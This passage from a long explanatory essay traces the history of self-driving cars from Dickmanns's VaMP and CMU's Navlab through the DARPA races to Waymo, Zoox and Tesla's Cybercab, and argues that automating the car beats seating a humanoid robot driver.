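Meanwhile, the argument about cables came back. Daimler-Benz was preparing a large European research programme, PROMETHEUS, and had proposed steering cars by the magnetic fields of cables in the middle of each lane. Dickmanns objected that this would make cars as inflexible as trains. A car with cameras could detect obstacles, change lanes and use the existing signs and markings for human drivers, without extra spending on roads. Carmakers' senior managers remained sceptical about autonomous driving until 1991, but agreed to study cameras as an aid for drivers. More than a dozen carmakers and about five times as many universities took part in PROMETHEUS.

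In 1992 VaMoRs began driving in ordinary public traffic. This was possible partly because it had a military number plate, so the group needed approval from an army safety officer rather than the civil authorities. The test rules required more than one person on board.

By 1994 the computers were small enough for a saloon car, a Mercedes 500 SEL called VaMP. A motor on the steering wheel's shaft steered the car, and a modified hydraulic system worked the brakes. One camera platform was by the rear-view mirror and another faced backwards. The safety driver in the front left seat was "always in charge", according to the group's page *Sedan car VaMP 1993*, and an operator behind watched the computers. Near Paris that autumn, VaMP drove in three-lane traffic at up to 130 km/h. The system prompted the safety driver before changing lanes, and the driver agreed by switching on the indicator.

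### Carnegie Mellon's Navlab

DARPA funded its own vehicles in the 1980s to test new computers. One, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, weighed eight tonnes and steered like a tank, by driving the wheels on each side at different speeds. The safety crew followed it on foot, ready to press a stop button on the outside.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh chose a van that people could ride in and drive, and *NAVLAB* (Dowling, Guzikowski and colleagues, 1987) describes how the team converted it. A motor under the steering column turned it through a toothed belt, and could move it from one extreme to the other in two seconds. The team made the motor strong enough to steer but weak enough for a person to overpower in an emergency. Musashi, the Tokyo humanoid, has much the same safeguard in its weak motors, but it steers far more slowly.

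To control the van's speed, Dowling and colleagues put a hydraulic pump and motor between the engine and the wheels. A single voltage set the speed, and lowering the voltage slowed the van. This was simpler than having a computer work the gearbox and brakes as a driver does. The ordinary brakes stayed in place for emergencies, and a light touch on the brake pedal returned control to the human driver. Video cameras and a scanning laser sensed the road. Five racks of equipment filled one side of the van, which had a 20-kilowatt generator and room for researchers to work while it moved.

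### Two long drives in 1995

In 1995 both groups took their newest cars on long trips. Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan. A few months later, partly in response, Dickmanns's group drove VaMP from Munich to a meeting in Odense, Denmark.

| | Navlab 5, July 1995 | VaMP, November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One camera below the rear-view mirror | Forward cameras by the rear-view mirror |
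| Steering | Electric motor on the steering wheel | Motor on the steering wheel's shaft |
| Speed | A person worked the throttle and brake | The computer controlled both |
| Share the computer steered | 2,797 of 2,849 miles (98.2%) | About 95% of the distance, more than 1,600 km in total |
| What else people did | Took over in low sun, in shadow and on new roads without markings | Chose the desired speed, started lane changes, took over at roadworks |

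Navlab 5 has the higher percentage, but its computer only steered. The researchers worked the pedals throughout, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. In today's terms, the person's role was close to Level 1 on the American trip and Level 2 on the German one, though Dickmanns was aiming for full automation from the start.

VaMP drove up to about 160 km without a person taking over and made more than 400 lane changes, according to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, another page from the Munich group. It reached 180 km/h on an empty section, where the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles that the cameras could not pick up in time. It could not handle German roadworks, where yellow lane markings override the white ones, because the two look alike in a black-and-white image (Dickmanns).

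Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues designed Navlab 5's equipment as a portable kit that would work in any passenger car (*PANS*, 1995). People want the same from a humanoid driver, but this kit used a camera, a computer and a motor on the wheel. Jochem recalls in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) that he and Pomerleau built the system in about four months for under $20,000. One computer sat between the front seats, and the system drew its power from the cigarette lighter. They measured the car's speed by satellite to avoid connecting anything to its electronics.

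The main alternative to this approach was still to automate the road. The US government was also paying for research on smart highways, with magnets and sensors that could guide cars. Pomerleau argued that gradually adding automation to cars was more practical than rebuilding every road. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) dates carmakers' acceptance of this view to the years after DARPA's robot car races.

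### The DARPA races

According to Electronic Design, Congress had asked for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA tried to speed up the technology with prizes. For the first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, it offered $1 million for the fastest car to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Nobody was allowed to ride in the cars or control them remotely. No car finished, and the best covered 7.32 miles.

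In October 2005 DARPA held a second, 132-mile race with double the prize. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford, won. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, describes the car in *Toward Robotic Cars*. Five laser scanners and a colour camera pointed forward from a roof rack, radar covered greater distances, and six computers sat in the boot. Custom electronics sent commands directly to the throttle, brakes, gears and steering.

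The roof was a better place for the sensors than the driver's head, because a laser mounted higher can detect the ground further ahead. Even so, Stanley's lasers reached only about 26 metres. At its top speed of nearly 40 mph, Stanley covered that distance in about a second and a half, too little time to brake or swerve safely. The team therefore used the lasers to identify a patch of safe ground just in front of the car. A program learned the colour and texture of that patch and searched the camera image for similar ground further away. It updated what it had learned ten times a second and extended the car's range by up to 200 metres.

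The first two races had no moving obstacles, but the Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Eleven robot cars and about three dozen cars with human drivers shared the streets of a mock town and had to obey California's traffic rules. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, and Stanford's Junior won $1 million for second place, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). Stanley had needed to watch only the road ahead, but Junior had to see in every direction. Its main sensor, a laser unit on the roof, spun ten times a second and scanned 64 lines at once. A person has to turn their head to get the same view, and so would a robot with cameras in its head.

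DARPA also gave some teams research funding for the 2007 race, which encouraged them to find industry sponsors, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009). General Motors worked with Carnegie Mellon, and Volkswagen with Stanford. Carmakers could supply access to the vehicle's own controls, which most laboratories had needed to build for themselves.

Even the motorcycle in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge had no robot rider. Anthony Levandowski's team from Berkeley entered Ghostrider, which balanced itself by steering and carried its sensors and computer on its frame. It fell over at the start. Yamaha's robot motorcycle rider, Motobot, appeared eleven years later.

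### When production cars gained electronic controls

For decades, automating a car meant adding motors to controls designed to be worked by hand and foot. During the 1990s and 2000s, carmakers added many of these motors themselves, mostly for reasons unrelated to self-driving. Electronic throttles helped them meet emissions limits. Electric power steering saved fuel, and stability control needed a computer that could brake individual wheels. Hybrid cars needed electronics to combine ordinary braking with braking by the electric motor.

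Princeton's team in the Urban Challenge used a Ford Escape Hybrid. Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2007 Urban Challenge* explains how the car's factory-fitted electronics let the students avoid building actuators for the steering and pedals. Pressing the accelerator in a car like this changes the signal from a sensor instead of pulling on a cable, and the car's computer controls the engine accordingly. Other sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the brake pedal and how hard they are twisting the steering wheel. The students built circuits that imitated these three signals and added a switch to connect them to the car's computer. The car then responded as if a person were pressing the pedals and turning the wheel.

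In an older car, something has to push the pedal, whether a foot, a motor or a humanoid. In Princeton's Ford, a humanoid's leg would press the pedal only so that a sensor could turn the movement into a voltage, and a small circuit could produce that voltage directly. The leg would still have some use in the many cars that lack such electronics or whose makers won't allow access to them.

A prototype with a safety driver can rely on the car's own motors, because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, with more effort, if the power steering fails. A driverless car needs a second way to steer and brake, which is one reason robotaxi companies have asked manufacturers for specially modified versions of their models.

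### Google's car without a steering wheel

Google began its project in 2009 and recruited many people from the DARPA teams, including Thrun, Urmson and Levandowski. Its first cars were mostly Toyota Priuses with a spinning laser scanner on the roof. A safety driver sat at the wheel and a colleague monitored the software. In *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (2022), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes riding on freeways near Google's headquarters in April 2012 with a man in the driver's seat who kept his hands and feet off the controls.

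Google then lent cars to employees for motorway commuting on condition that they kept watching the road, but many did not. Cameras in the cars recorded one man turning round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. Google decided that people were poorly suited to supervising a system that drives well most of the time, and that it should aim to remove them from the task.

In May 2014 Google showed a small two-seat car, later known as Firefly, with no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers had one button to start the trip and another to stop it. The car's top speed was 25 mph, and its rounded shape gave the roof sensor a clear view in all directions. California required test cars to have controls that a person could use to take over, so Google added a removable wheel and pedals for trials on public roads there. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas,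 in a Firefly with no steering wheel or pedals.

Waymo, as the project was called by then, retired the Fireflies in June 2017. It said it could bring the technology to more people sooner with Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which were mass-produced, could travel at full speed and had ordinary comforts such as proper heating. The law probably mattered too, because a minivan that kept its driver's controls avoided the obstacles NHTSA had identified in its 2016 letter.

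Chrysler supplied the Pacificas with electrical systems and chassis modified for Waymo's equipment. The automated driving system did not use the steering wheel, which simply turned along with the road wheels. In November 2017 Waymo announced that some Pacificas were driving in the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Going back to an ordinary model had been easy for Waymo, because the sensors, the computer and the commands to the steering all worked the same way with or without a steering wheel. Waymo's later vehicles, electric Jaguars and then vans built by the Chinese company Zeekr, also kept their steering wheels.

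General Motors' subsidiary Cruise unveiled the Origin, a boxy shuttle with no manual controls, in 2020, and GM asked NHTSA for an exemption two years later. Meanwhile Cruise ran its service with converted Chevrolet Bolts, and Brooks took three rides through San Francisco in May 2022 with both front seats empty. In 2024 GM dropped the Origin for a new Bolt, which its chief executive, Mary Barra, said would avoid the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design.

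### Robotaxis built without controls

Leaving out the steering wheel and pedals lets a taxi carry a paying passenger in the driver's seat, frees space, and removes controls that a passenger might grab. It also saves the maker the cost of the parts. But it doesn't improve the driving, so the decision depends on whether these advantages are worth a dispute with the regulator.

American law lets NHTSA exempt a limited number of vehicles from a safety standard for a limited time, for example when the manufacturer shows that the vehicle is at least as safe overall. NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle to Nuro in February 2020. Nuro's small delivery robot carried no people, so NHTSA let it omit mirrors, a normal windscreen and a reversing display. In 2022 the agency rewrote its crash-protection standards so that a vehicle without manual controls does not need a driver's seat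 or a steering-column airbag, although it must still protect its passengers equally well.

Zoox designed its robotaxi without a driver from the beginning. Four passengers sit in two rows that face each other, the vehicle drives equally well in either direction, and groups of sensors on its upper corners cover every side. Zoox first certified that the vehicle met all the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification in 2023. They settled the matter in August 2025, when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstration use and Zoox had to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles complied with the standards. Zoox began free public rides in Las Vegas the following month, and the exemption of July 2026 allows it to charge fares.

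Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and uses cameras as its main sensors. Tesla put it into service in Austin around September 2026 after certifying it without an exemption, as Zoox had once done with its own vehicle. NHTSA's investigation of that certification could end in a settlement like Zoox's, but Tesla may also benefit if the agency completes its proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement. An exemption limits production, which matters more to Tesla than to Zoox because Tesla plans to build Cybercabs in very large numbers.

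A humanoid could in principle drive a Waymo Jaguar using the car's ordinary controls, but it could only ride in a Zoox or a Cybercab as a passenger.

### Did the car replace a humanoid driver?

Self-driving cars came before humanoid drivers, although people sometimes describe vehicle automation as having "replaced" a robot chauffeur. Stanford had a car following a white line by the early 1970s, and VaMoRs reached 96 km/h in 1987. The first humanoids to operate vehicles, the Japanese HRP robots, did so around 2002. DARPA held its car races from 2004 to 2007 and first asked robots to drive a utility vehicle in the December 2013 trials of its Robotics Challenge. None of the major road programmes, from Tsukuba to Zoox, started with a humanoid.

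The closest the car industry came to a humanoid driver was Volkswagen's test-driving robot in Braunschweig. It did not have a human shape, and it came after Dickmanns's group had driven its self-driving car to Denmark.

Humanoid drivers were more common in fiction, but fiction also had cars that drove themselves. Isaac Asimov, whose roboticist Gerrigel recommended one robot to run all of a farmer's machines, had already published "Sally", a story about cars with robot brains, in 1953. In the 1990 film *Total Recall*, a taxi has a talking mechanical driver built only from the waist up. The car in the television series *Knight Rider*, which began in 1982, talks and can drive itself.

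In the early years, engineers had good practical reasons not to use a humanoid driver. The computers that drove Navlab filled five racks, and Honda did not show a humanoid that could walk without an outside power supply or computer until December 1996, the year after the two long drives. The engineers also wanted to solve the problem of seeing and understanding the road, and arms and legs would have added a second research problem.

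Vehicle automation prevailed over the automated road, which large companies and governments had supported for decades. Nobody fairly compared vehicle automation with a humanoid driver. Engineers did borrow from the human driver, putting cameras near the driver's eye level and motors on the steering column, and they kept a person in the seat to correct mistakes. As computers shrank and cars gained electronic controls, engineers moved the sensors to the roof and corners, stopped using motors on the column to steer, and eventually left the seat empty.

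## The argument that the car itself is the robot

The argument for automating the car instead of building a humanoid driver came after the fact, largely from people trying to explain why AI reached the roads before it reached people's homes. In the newsletter essay *Form Before Data*, adlrocha writes that the car was "already the right shape" for its task because it rolls, steers and has places to put cameras. The Financial Times opinion article *AI does not mean the robots are coming* contrasts the car, which can already move and carries its own power source, with a robot limb, which needs more motors for each direction it bends.

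The argument is about where the hardware should go, so it helps to know what the hardware does in a current robotaxi.

### From sensors to brakes

Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* sums up the process as "Sense, Solve, Go". The car has to record its surroundings, work out where it is, identify other road users, predict what they will do, choose a path, and operate the steering and brakes. It repeats these steps many times a second.

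Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. A camera records the light that objects reflect, so its images show the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. A single image does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it, and the camera needs light and contrast. Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times their return:

distance = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels to the object and back. An echo after half a millionth of a second comes from an object 75 metres away. Many such measurements make a three-dimensional picture, and they work as well at night as during the day.

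Radar uses radio waves, which get through fog, rain and snow better than light but usually give a coarser picture. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo:

closing speed = frequency shift × wavelength / 2

Car radars use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, so a frequency shift of 10,000 cycles a second means the gap is closing at 20 metres a second, or about 45 mph.

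Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views all round the car up to 500 metres away. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to the news site Electrek. Waymo (2026) says it could use fewer cameras because each now has 17 megapixels. Short-range lidars measure nearby objects to within centimetres, which matters when somebody opens the door of a parked car. Microphones around the roof dome pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

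Tesla's Cybercab has far fewer sensors. In *Tesla Cybercab Roundup*, Alvarez (2026) counts eight exterior cameras: two on the windscreen, one on the front bumper, one at the rear, one in each door pillar and one on each front wing. The only radar is inside the cabin, where it measures the passengers' size so that the airbags can adjust.

| | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
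| Cameras covering the road | 13 | 8 |
| Lidars | 4 | None |
| Radars covering the road | 6 | None |
| Computer | Uses Waymo's own chips | Similar to Hardware 4, the computer in Tesla's ordinary cars |
| Steering wheel and pedals | Yes | No |

The car then has to find its own position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, especially between tall buildings, which is too large an error for choosing a lane. Waymo makes detailed maps in advance and matches them with live sensor data, according to the trade publication Automotive Dive. A typical system of this kind predicts the car's position from its last position and movement, works out where the mapped kerbs and walls should appear, and corrects the position until they line up with the lidar points. Ernst Dickmanns's vans predicted and corrected the position of lane edges in much the same way in the 1980s.

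Next, programs trained on many examples find the other road users and estimate the position, size, speed and type of each. Predicting what they will do is harder, because each could do several things. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out to pass it but might stop, so the software considers both possibilities. A planning program then scores the paths the car could take on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and comfort, and picks the best. Tesla has combined these steps. According to adlrocha, a single neural network has turned camera images into driving commands since version 12 of Tesla's driving software, replacing the older hand-written rules.

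Finally, the car's electronics carry out the commands. The Cybercab has an electric brake at each wheel, with no brake fluid, and a motor steers the wheels, with no shaft connecting them to the cabin. Alvarez reports that when Tesla's staff have to move a Cybercab manually, they use a virtual joystick on the touchscreen.

A driverless car also needs backups in case a part breaks. Waymo's cars have them for steering and braking, according to Automotive Dive. The Cybercab has a backup in its low-voltage power supply, so Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) advises rescuers that cutting the battery cable alone may not switch the electronics off.

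The car also has to handle conditions outside its operational design domain. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers the company's Model Y robotaxis, excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds from that domain. If a robotaxi meets such conditions unexpectedly, it should pull over at the nearest safe place, park and alert Tesla's support staff.

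### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

For nearly two decades, engineers agreed that a driverless car needed several kinds of sensor to make up for each other's weaknesses, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, disagreed. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports that in 2019 he called lidar "expensive and unnecessary" and said anyone relying on it was "doomed".

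Musk's main argument is that people drive with their eyes and without lasers, so a car with good cameras and a good enough computer should be able to do the same. When critics raised sun glare, he answered that Tesla would use "direct photon counting", according to the news site Teslarati. This means using the camera's raw light measurements, which hold more detail in very bright and very dark areas than a finished picture. In early 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, described self-driving as "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" (Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026)).

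Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of this. In August 2026 he agreed that people can drive with just their eyes, and called cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. He thinks they are not enough for a car that must be much safer than a person, because with weak sensing the "safety curve" of improvement "flattens out way too early". More training can correct mistakes in interpreting an image, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the sensors missed. He gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix, where the cameras recorded almost nothing but the lidar still detected a person on foot. He also acknowledged that more sensors make the system more complex (CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026)).

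Invented numbers show why Waymo values a second kind of sensor. If the cameras and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But failures are not fully independent. If very heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, that rain causes nearly all the remaining misses, and the car has to avoid driving in it. Using several kinds of sensor therefore helps most when they fail for different reasons. Darkness, for example, impairs a camera but not a lidar.

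The evidence from both companies has gaps. While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The comparison is useful, but Waymo designed its system around all three, and a company that started with cameras alone might do better with them. In August, Waymo (2026) wrote that more than 200 million miles of driving had made the case for several sensors "clear". Those miles show that the combination works, but not how a camera-only fleet would have done on the same roads.

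Tesla has driven far fewer unsupervised miles than Waymo. In the summer of 2026 Elluswamy cited 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents" as support for using only cameras. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a commentator who objects that Tesla decides what counts as notable, and that the distance is less than 0.2% of what Waymo had driven by March. A standard statistical rule is that, after n miles with no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 / n, which for 380,000 miles is one incident every 127,000 miles. The figure given at the Cybercab's launch in September was one million unsupervised miles, compared with Waymo's 220 million.

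The clearest evidence that darkness limits Tesla's cars comes from Musk. In early October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that a grey animal on a grey road reflects little light and is hard for a camera to pick out, while lidar emits its own light. When the service opened in June 2025, it took ride requests until midnight. Tesla's April 2026 plan for its Model Y robotaxis describes them as able to drive at all times of day and night, so the service runs shorter hours than the plan would allow.

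This supports Waymo's view for driving in the dark, although a human driver might miss a grey kitten too. Tesla has shown that some driverless taxis can run on cameras alone. Its approach relies heavily on better computing, and AI5, the computer Musk had promoted as the key to the next stage, will not be available in volume until mid-2027 (Electrek's *Tesla delays next-gen AI5 chip to mid-2027* (2025)).

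The builders of Musashi, the Tokyo humanoid, relied on the same comparison with human eyes as Musk. A humanoid that relies on cameras would have the same trouble in the dark as a Tesla, and would also have to look out from inside the cabin. Tesla and Waymo disagree about which sensors a car needs, but both put their sensors on the car.

### The premises

The argument against a humanoid driver goes like this:

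1. Driving needs very few outputs, and the car already has the motors to produce them.
2. Sensors on the car's body can cover more of the road than sensors in a robot's head.
3. Arms and legs between the computer and the controls add delay, cost and parts that can fail, and the robot takes up a seat.
4. So a human shape adds nothing to driving.

**Few outputs.** Engineers often treat a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In this simple model,

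change in direction per second = v × tan(δ) / L

change in speed per second = a

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the distance between the axles, and a is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The car's direction and speed then determine where it goes. The computer therefore chooses only two numbers, δ and a. To follow a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car with 2.9 metres between its axles needs tan(δ) = 2.9 / 20, which gives an angle of about 8 degrees. A motor on the steering rack can set this directly. In many cars, a humanoid would have to turn the steering wheel about 15 times as far, or roughly 125 degrees, to get the same result.

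The model is less accurate in fast bends and on ice, where the tyres slip, but the driver still has only the steering, the accelerator and the brake. A computer that brakes each wheel separately, as stability control does, has more control than a driver, whose pedal cannot brake one wheel independently of the others.

A humanoid has to coordinate many joints to produce the same two numbers. adlrocha says humanoids usually have 20 to 40 actuators, and the go-kart driver G1PO has slightly more. The car also moves along a surface, cannot fall over in normal driving and has nothing to drop.

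The number of outputs needed to drive a car will not change. Whether a car already has the motors depends on its age, and even an ordinary new car lacks the backups.

Cameras on a car's body have a better view than a robot in the driver's seat would. A driver's eyes are about two metres behind the front bumper, so when a parked van hides a side street, the car's nose has to stick out about two metres before the driver can see round the van. At 5 mph, this takes nearly a second. A camera on the bumper or front wing can see the side street as soon as the nose passes the van. The windscreen pillars would also block part of the robot's view and, unlike cameras around the car, it could not look in every direction at once.

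Sensors outside the car get dirty. Waymo had to build cleaning systems to keep rain, grime and ice off its cameras, while a robot in the cabin can look through glass that the wipers clean. Tesla puts two of the Cybercab's cameras on the windscreen, and the car keeps air moving in the cabin even when the climate system appears to be off, partly to keep the view clear. This is a reason to put some sensors behind glass, but they can be mounted there without a humanoid robot.

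A humanoid could also receive images from cameras on the car. It would then have as good a view as any robotaxi, but only in cars already fitted with them, so it would lose its main advantage of being able to drive any car.

**Delay.** Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, when a child steps into the road. The distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² / (2 × b)

where t is the time before the brakes take hold and b is how quickly the car slows down. For hard braking on a dry road, b is about 7 metres per second, every second. Braking alone then takes about 12.8 metres. Each extra 0.1 second before braking starts adds 13.4 × 0.1 = 1.3 metres.

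A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the child instead reaches the child at a speed equal to the square root of 2 × b × the extra stopping distance, where b is the braking deceleration. For an extra 1.3 metres, this is about 4.3 metres a second, or nearly 10 mph.

| Extra delay | Extra distance at 30 mph | Speed at impact | Extra distance at 70 mph | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
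| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 10 mph | 3.1 m | 15 mph |
| 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 17 mph | 9.4 m | 26 mph |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 22 mph | 15.6 m | 33 mph |

These delays are examples, and actual delays depend on the robot. A humanoid could keep one foot over the brake and press the pedal quickly with a strong motor. People often need a second or more to notice a hazard and move a foot, so a humanoid with a fast computer might well stop the car sooner than a human driver. A car with the same computer and electronic brakes would stop sooner still, because the computer would signal the brakes directly instead of moving a leg to press the pedal.

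According to the Financial Times article, the motors and gears in robot limbs add bulk, cost and components that "can and will break down". A humanoid driver adds these parts to a car whose own steering and brakes can still fail. Suppose the robot uses 20 joints to drive, seven in each arm and six in one leg, and each joint has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. The chance that at least one fails in an hour is about 1 in 5,000. If a car has two independent steering motors with the same failure rate, and either can steer alone, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

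The figures are made up, and the comparison is a little unfair to the humanoid, which might keep steering with one arm if the other failed. Two motors can also fail together if they share a wire or a software fault. But a car's designers can add a second motor fairly easily, while a humanoid's designers have to fit any spare parts into a body that still looks and bends like a person's.

A humanoid driver takes up a seat that a passenger could use. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), riders can use both of the Cybercab's seats, so a robot driver would halve the number of passengers the car can carry. The loss is small in a five-seat family car, because most trips don't fill it.

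The word "nothing" in the conclusion is slightly too strong, because a robot with arms could signal to pedestrians by hand. The car can do part of this with lights or a display. Understanding other people's gestures doesn't require a humanoid body. Tesla, for example, designed its Model Y robotaxi to respond to clear hand signals from police officers and firefighters.

The premises also support only the claims that a human body is unnecessary for steering, braking and watching the road, and that it makes some of this worse. Whether a family that already owns an old car and a humanoid should buy a new car depends on prices and on what else the robot can do.

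adlrocha also has an argument about data. People already drive cars in enormous numbers, and a camera-equipped car can record what is on the road and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. Tesla's cars have covered more than 10 billion miles with its supervised driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving", switched on. Nobody has a comparable record of how a robot's joints should move to steer a car, so a humanoid could not learn from it in the same way.

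A humanoid could also use data collected by ordinary cars, which weakens the data argument. One program could learn from that data how to steer and brake, and a second would only have to move the wheel and pedals to match. The size of Tesla's collection also doesn't settle which company is ahead. Waymo has driven over 200 times as many miles as Tesla without anyone in the driver's seat, although adlrocha writes that Tesla solved self-driving first.

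### What each design costs

A car without a humanoid driver still needs sensors and a computer, and their cost varies widely. The Model Y that Tesla first used as a robotaxi in Austin was an ordinary car that sold for about $38,000, according to Fortune (2025), and Musk promised in 2024 that the Cybercab would cost $30,000. A commenter on the economist David Friedman's blog argues that the self-driving hardware in a Tesla costs very little compared with the rest of the car, because cameras are "almost free" and other safety systems need most of the motors anyway. This is one reader's opinion, with no cost breakdown, but it is consistent with the Model Y's price.

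Waymo's approach has cost far more. In 2024, Sherwood News valued each Waymo Jaguar at up to $200,000. The Jaguar I-Pace sold new for around $70,000, so Waymo's equipment and installation may have accounted for as much as $130,000. Waymo expects its new system to be much cheaper because it has fewer sensors and because lidar and radar have become cheaper, but the company has not given a dollar figure in its announcements of the system.

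Unitree sells the G1, the humanoid that drove the go-kart, for about $16,000, according to adlrocha. Next to $130,000 this looks like a bargain, but the two prices don't buy the same thing. A G1 does not come with sensors and a computer that can drive safely in traffic, and at about 1.3 metres tall it might struggle to reach the wheel and pedals of a normal car. To match Waymo, the humanoid would need equally good sensors and computing. With those the same on both sides, the comparison becomes simpler:

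extra cost of the humanoid = cost of its limbs − cost of backup steering and brakes in the car

adlrocha estimates that actuators make up 30 to 40% of the cost of materials in an expensive humanoid, and that a single powerful one costs thousands of dollars. In a new car with electronic controls, the humanoid's limbs would very probably be the dearer side of the sum. In an old car with neither electronic steering nor electronic brakes, the result could go the other way.

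The robot's cost matters much less when it is spread over many miles. Tesla designed the Cybercab's battery to last 500,000 miles. If a $16,000 robot lasted as long, it would add 3.2 cents a mile, compared with the 20 cents a mile that Musk has suggested as the car's long-term operating cost. A taxi company could afford that if the humanoid were otherwise just as good. But at an average of 25 mph, 500,000 miles takes 20,000 hours. The factory humanoids that adlrocha describes had worked for a little more than 1,000 hours, so it is far from certain that a robot's joints would last that long.

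The same calculation helps explain why Tesla and Waymo chose different sensors. An extra $10,000 of lidar and radar adds 2 cents a mile to a taxi that runs for 500,000 miles. On a private car that lasts 150,000 miles, it adds nearly 7 cents a mile, and the buyer pays the full $10,000 at the start. Tesla planned from the beginning to put its system in cars it sells to the public.

A cheaper humanoid would not change the outputs, the sensor positions or the fact that limbs add some delay, which are matters of engineering. The extra cost and the value of the lost seat depend on prices, which are changing fast. The risk of failure depends partly on engineering and partly on prices, since better joints can be more reliable but also cost more. If humanoids became very cheap, the cost premise could fail in some cases while the others still held. The humanoid would then be a cheaper driver that stopped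 later and had a poorer view, which some owners might accept for moving a car around a yard.

### Cars that cannot drive themselves

A humanoid has its greatest advantage with the vehicles that people already own. Factories make roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so even if every new one could drive itself from tomorrow, replacing the existing ones would take more than 15 years. A humanoid could drive the existing vehicles in the meantime.

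Supporters of the vehicle-as-robot design reply that some existing cars need only new software. According to the Fortune article, Tesla could send its latest system overnight to hundreds of thousands of suitable cars in the United States once Musk considers it safe enough. Those cars are a tiny share of the world's total.

Other cars could be fitted with a kit, as Carnegie Mellon's minivan was in 1995, or with a seat robot like the ones used on test tracks. Either has most of the humanoid's advantage with old cars and few of its mechanical problems. But someone still has to install it and make sure it works safely with that model of car, which is a lot of work for a vehicle worth only a few thousand dollars.

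Humanoids are also scarce. Tesla's target for its Optimus humanoid was 50,000 units in 2026, according to adlrocha. Making one for every old car at that rate would take a great many years, so using humanoids would require new factories, just as replacing the cars would.

The objection would still hold for people who already owned a capable humanoid, but no humanoid can yet drive safely in traffic.

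### Work while the car is parked

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk wants your Tesla to have a mind of its own* quotes Musk's estimate that a car is in use for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, or 6%. The car's cameras and computer sit unused the rest of the time, while a humanoid could leave the car and cook, clean or carry boxes. This would spread the cost of an expensive machine over many jobs, as Asimov's roboticist Gerrigel recommended.

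One reply is that the car can work too. Musk gave his figure while proposing that private Teslas should earn money as taxis when their owners don't need them. This uses the sensors and computer as well as the rest of the car, which costs much more. A taxi that carries passengers for 50 hours a week is used five times as much as the average private car. But not every owner would want strangers in the car, and if many owners offered rides, fares would probably fall.

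A humanoid also cannot clean the kitchen while it drives the children to school. A self-driving car can take the children while the humanoid stays at home, or carry the humanoid to a job elsewhere, so a household with both machines gets more done than one that uses the humanoid as its driver. A humanoid driver has the greatest advantage when the trip includes other work, such as driving an old person to a clinic and helping them to the door. A self-driving car cannot give that help, and robotaxi companies have had to find other ways to cover some of the jobs that a taxi driver does besides driving.

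### A driver made of software

Waymo describes its business as "building a Driver and not a vehicle". The company installs its system, the Waymo Driver, in different models, including the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and the Ojai, a van built by the Chinese company Zeekr. It rearranges the sensors and adapts the software for each one. The driver is a separate product that can work in several cars, which is close to what people want from a humanoid, so the car alone is not really the robot.

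This is a fair correction to the slogan that the car itself is the robot, and it fits SAE International's terms, in which an automated driving system operates a vehicle. But it does not support giving the driver a human shape. Waymo's system moves between models because most of what it has learned about traffic applies to any car. A cyclist behaves in much the same way whether an Ojai or a Hyundai is approaching. The remaining differences between cars are manageable because the model of steering is simple. Engineers can measure the distance between each car's axles, the strength of its brakes and the positions of its sensors, and adjust the software.

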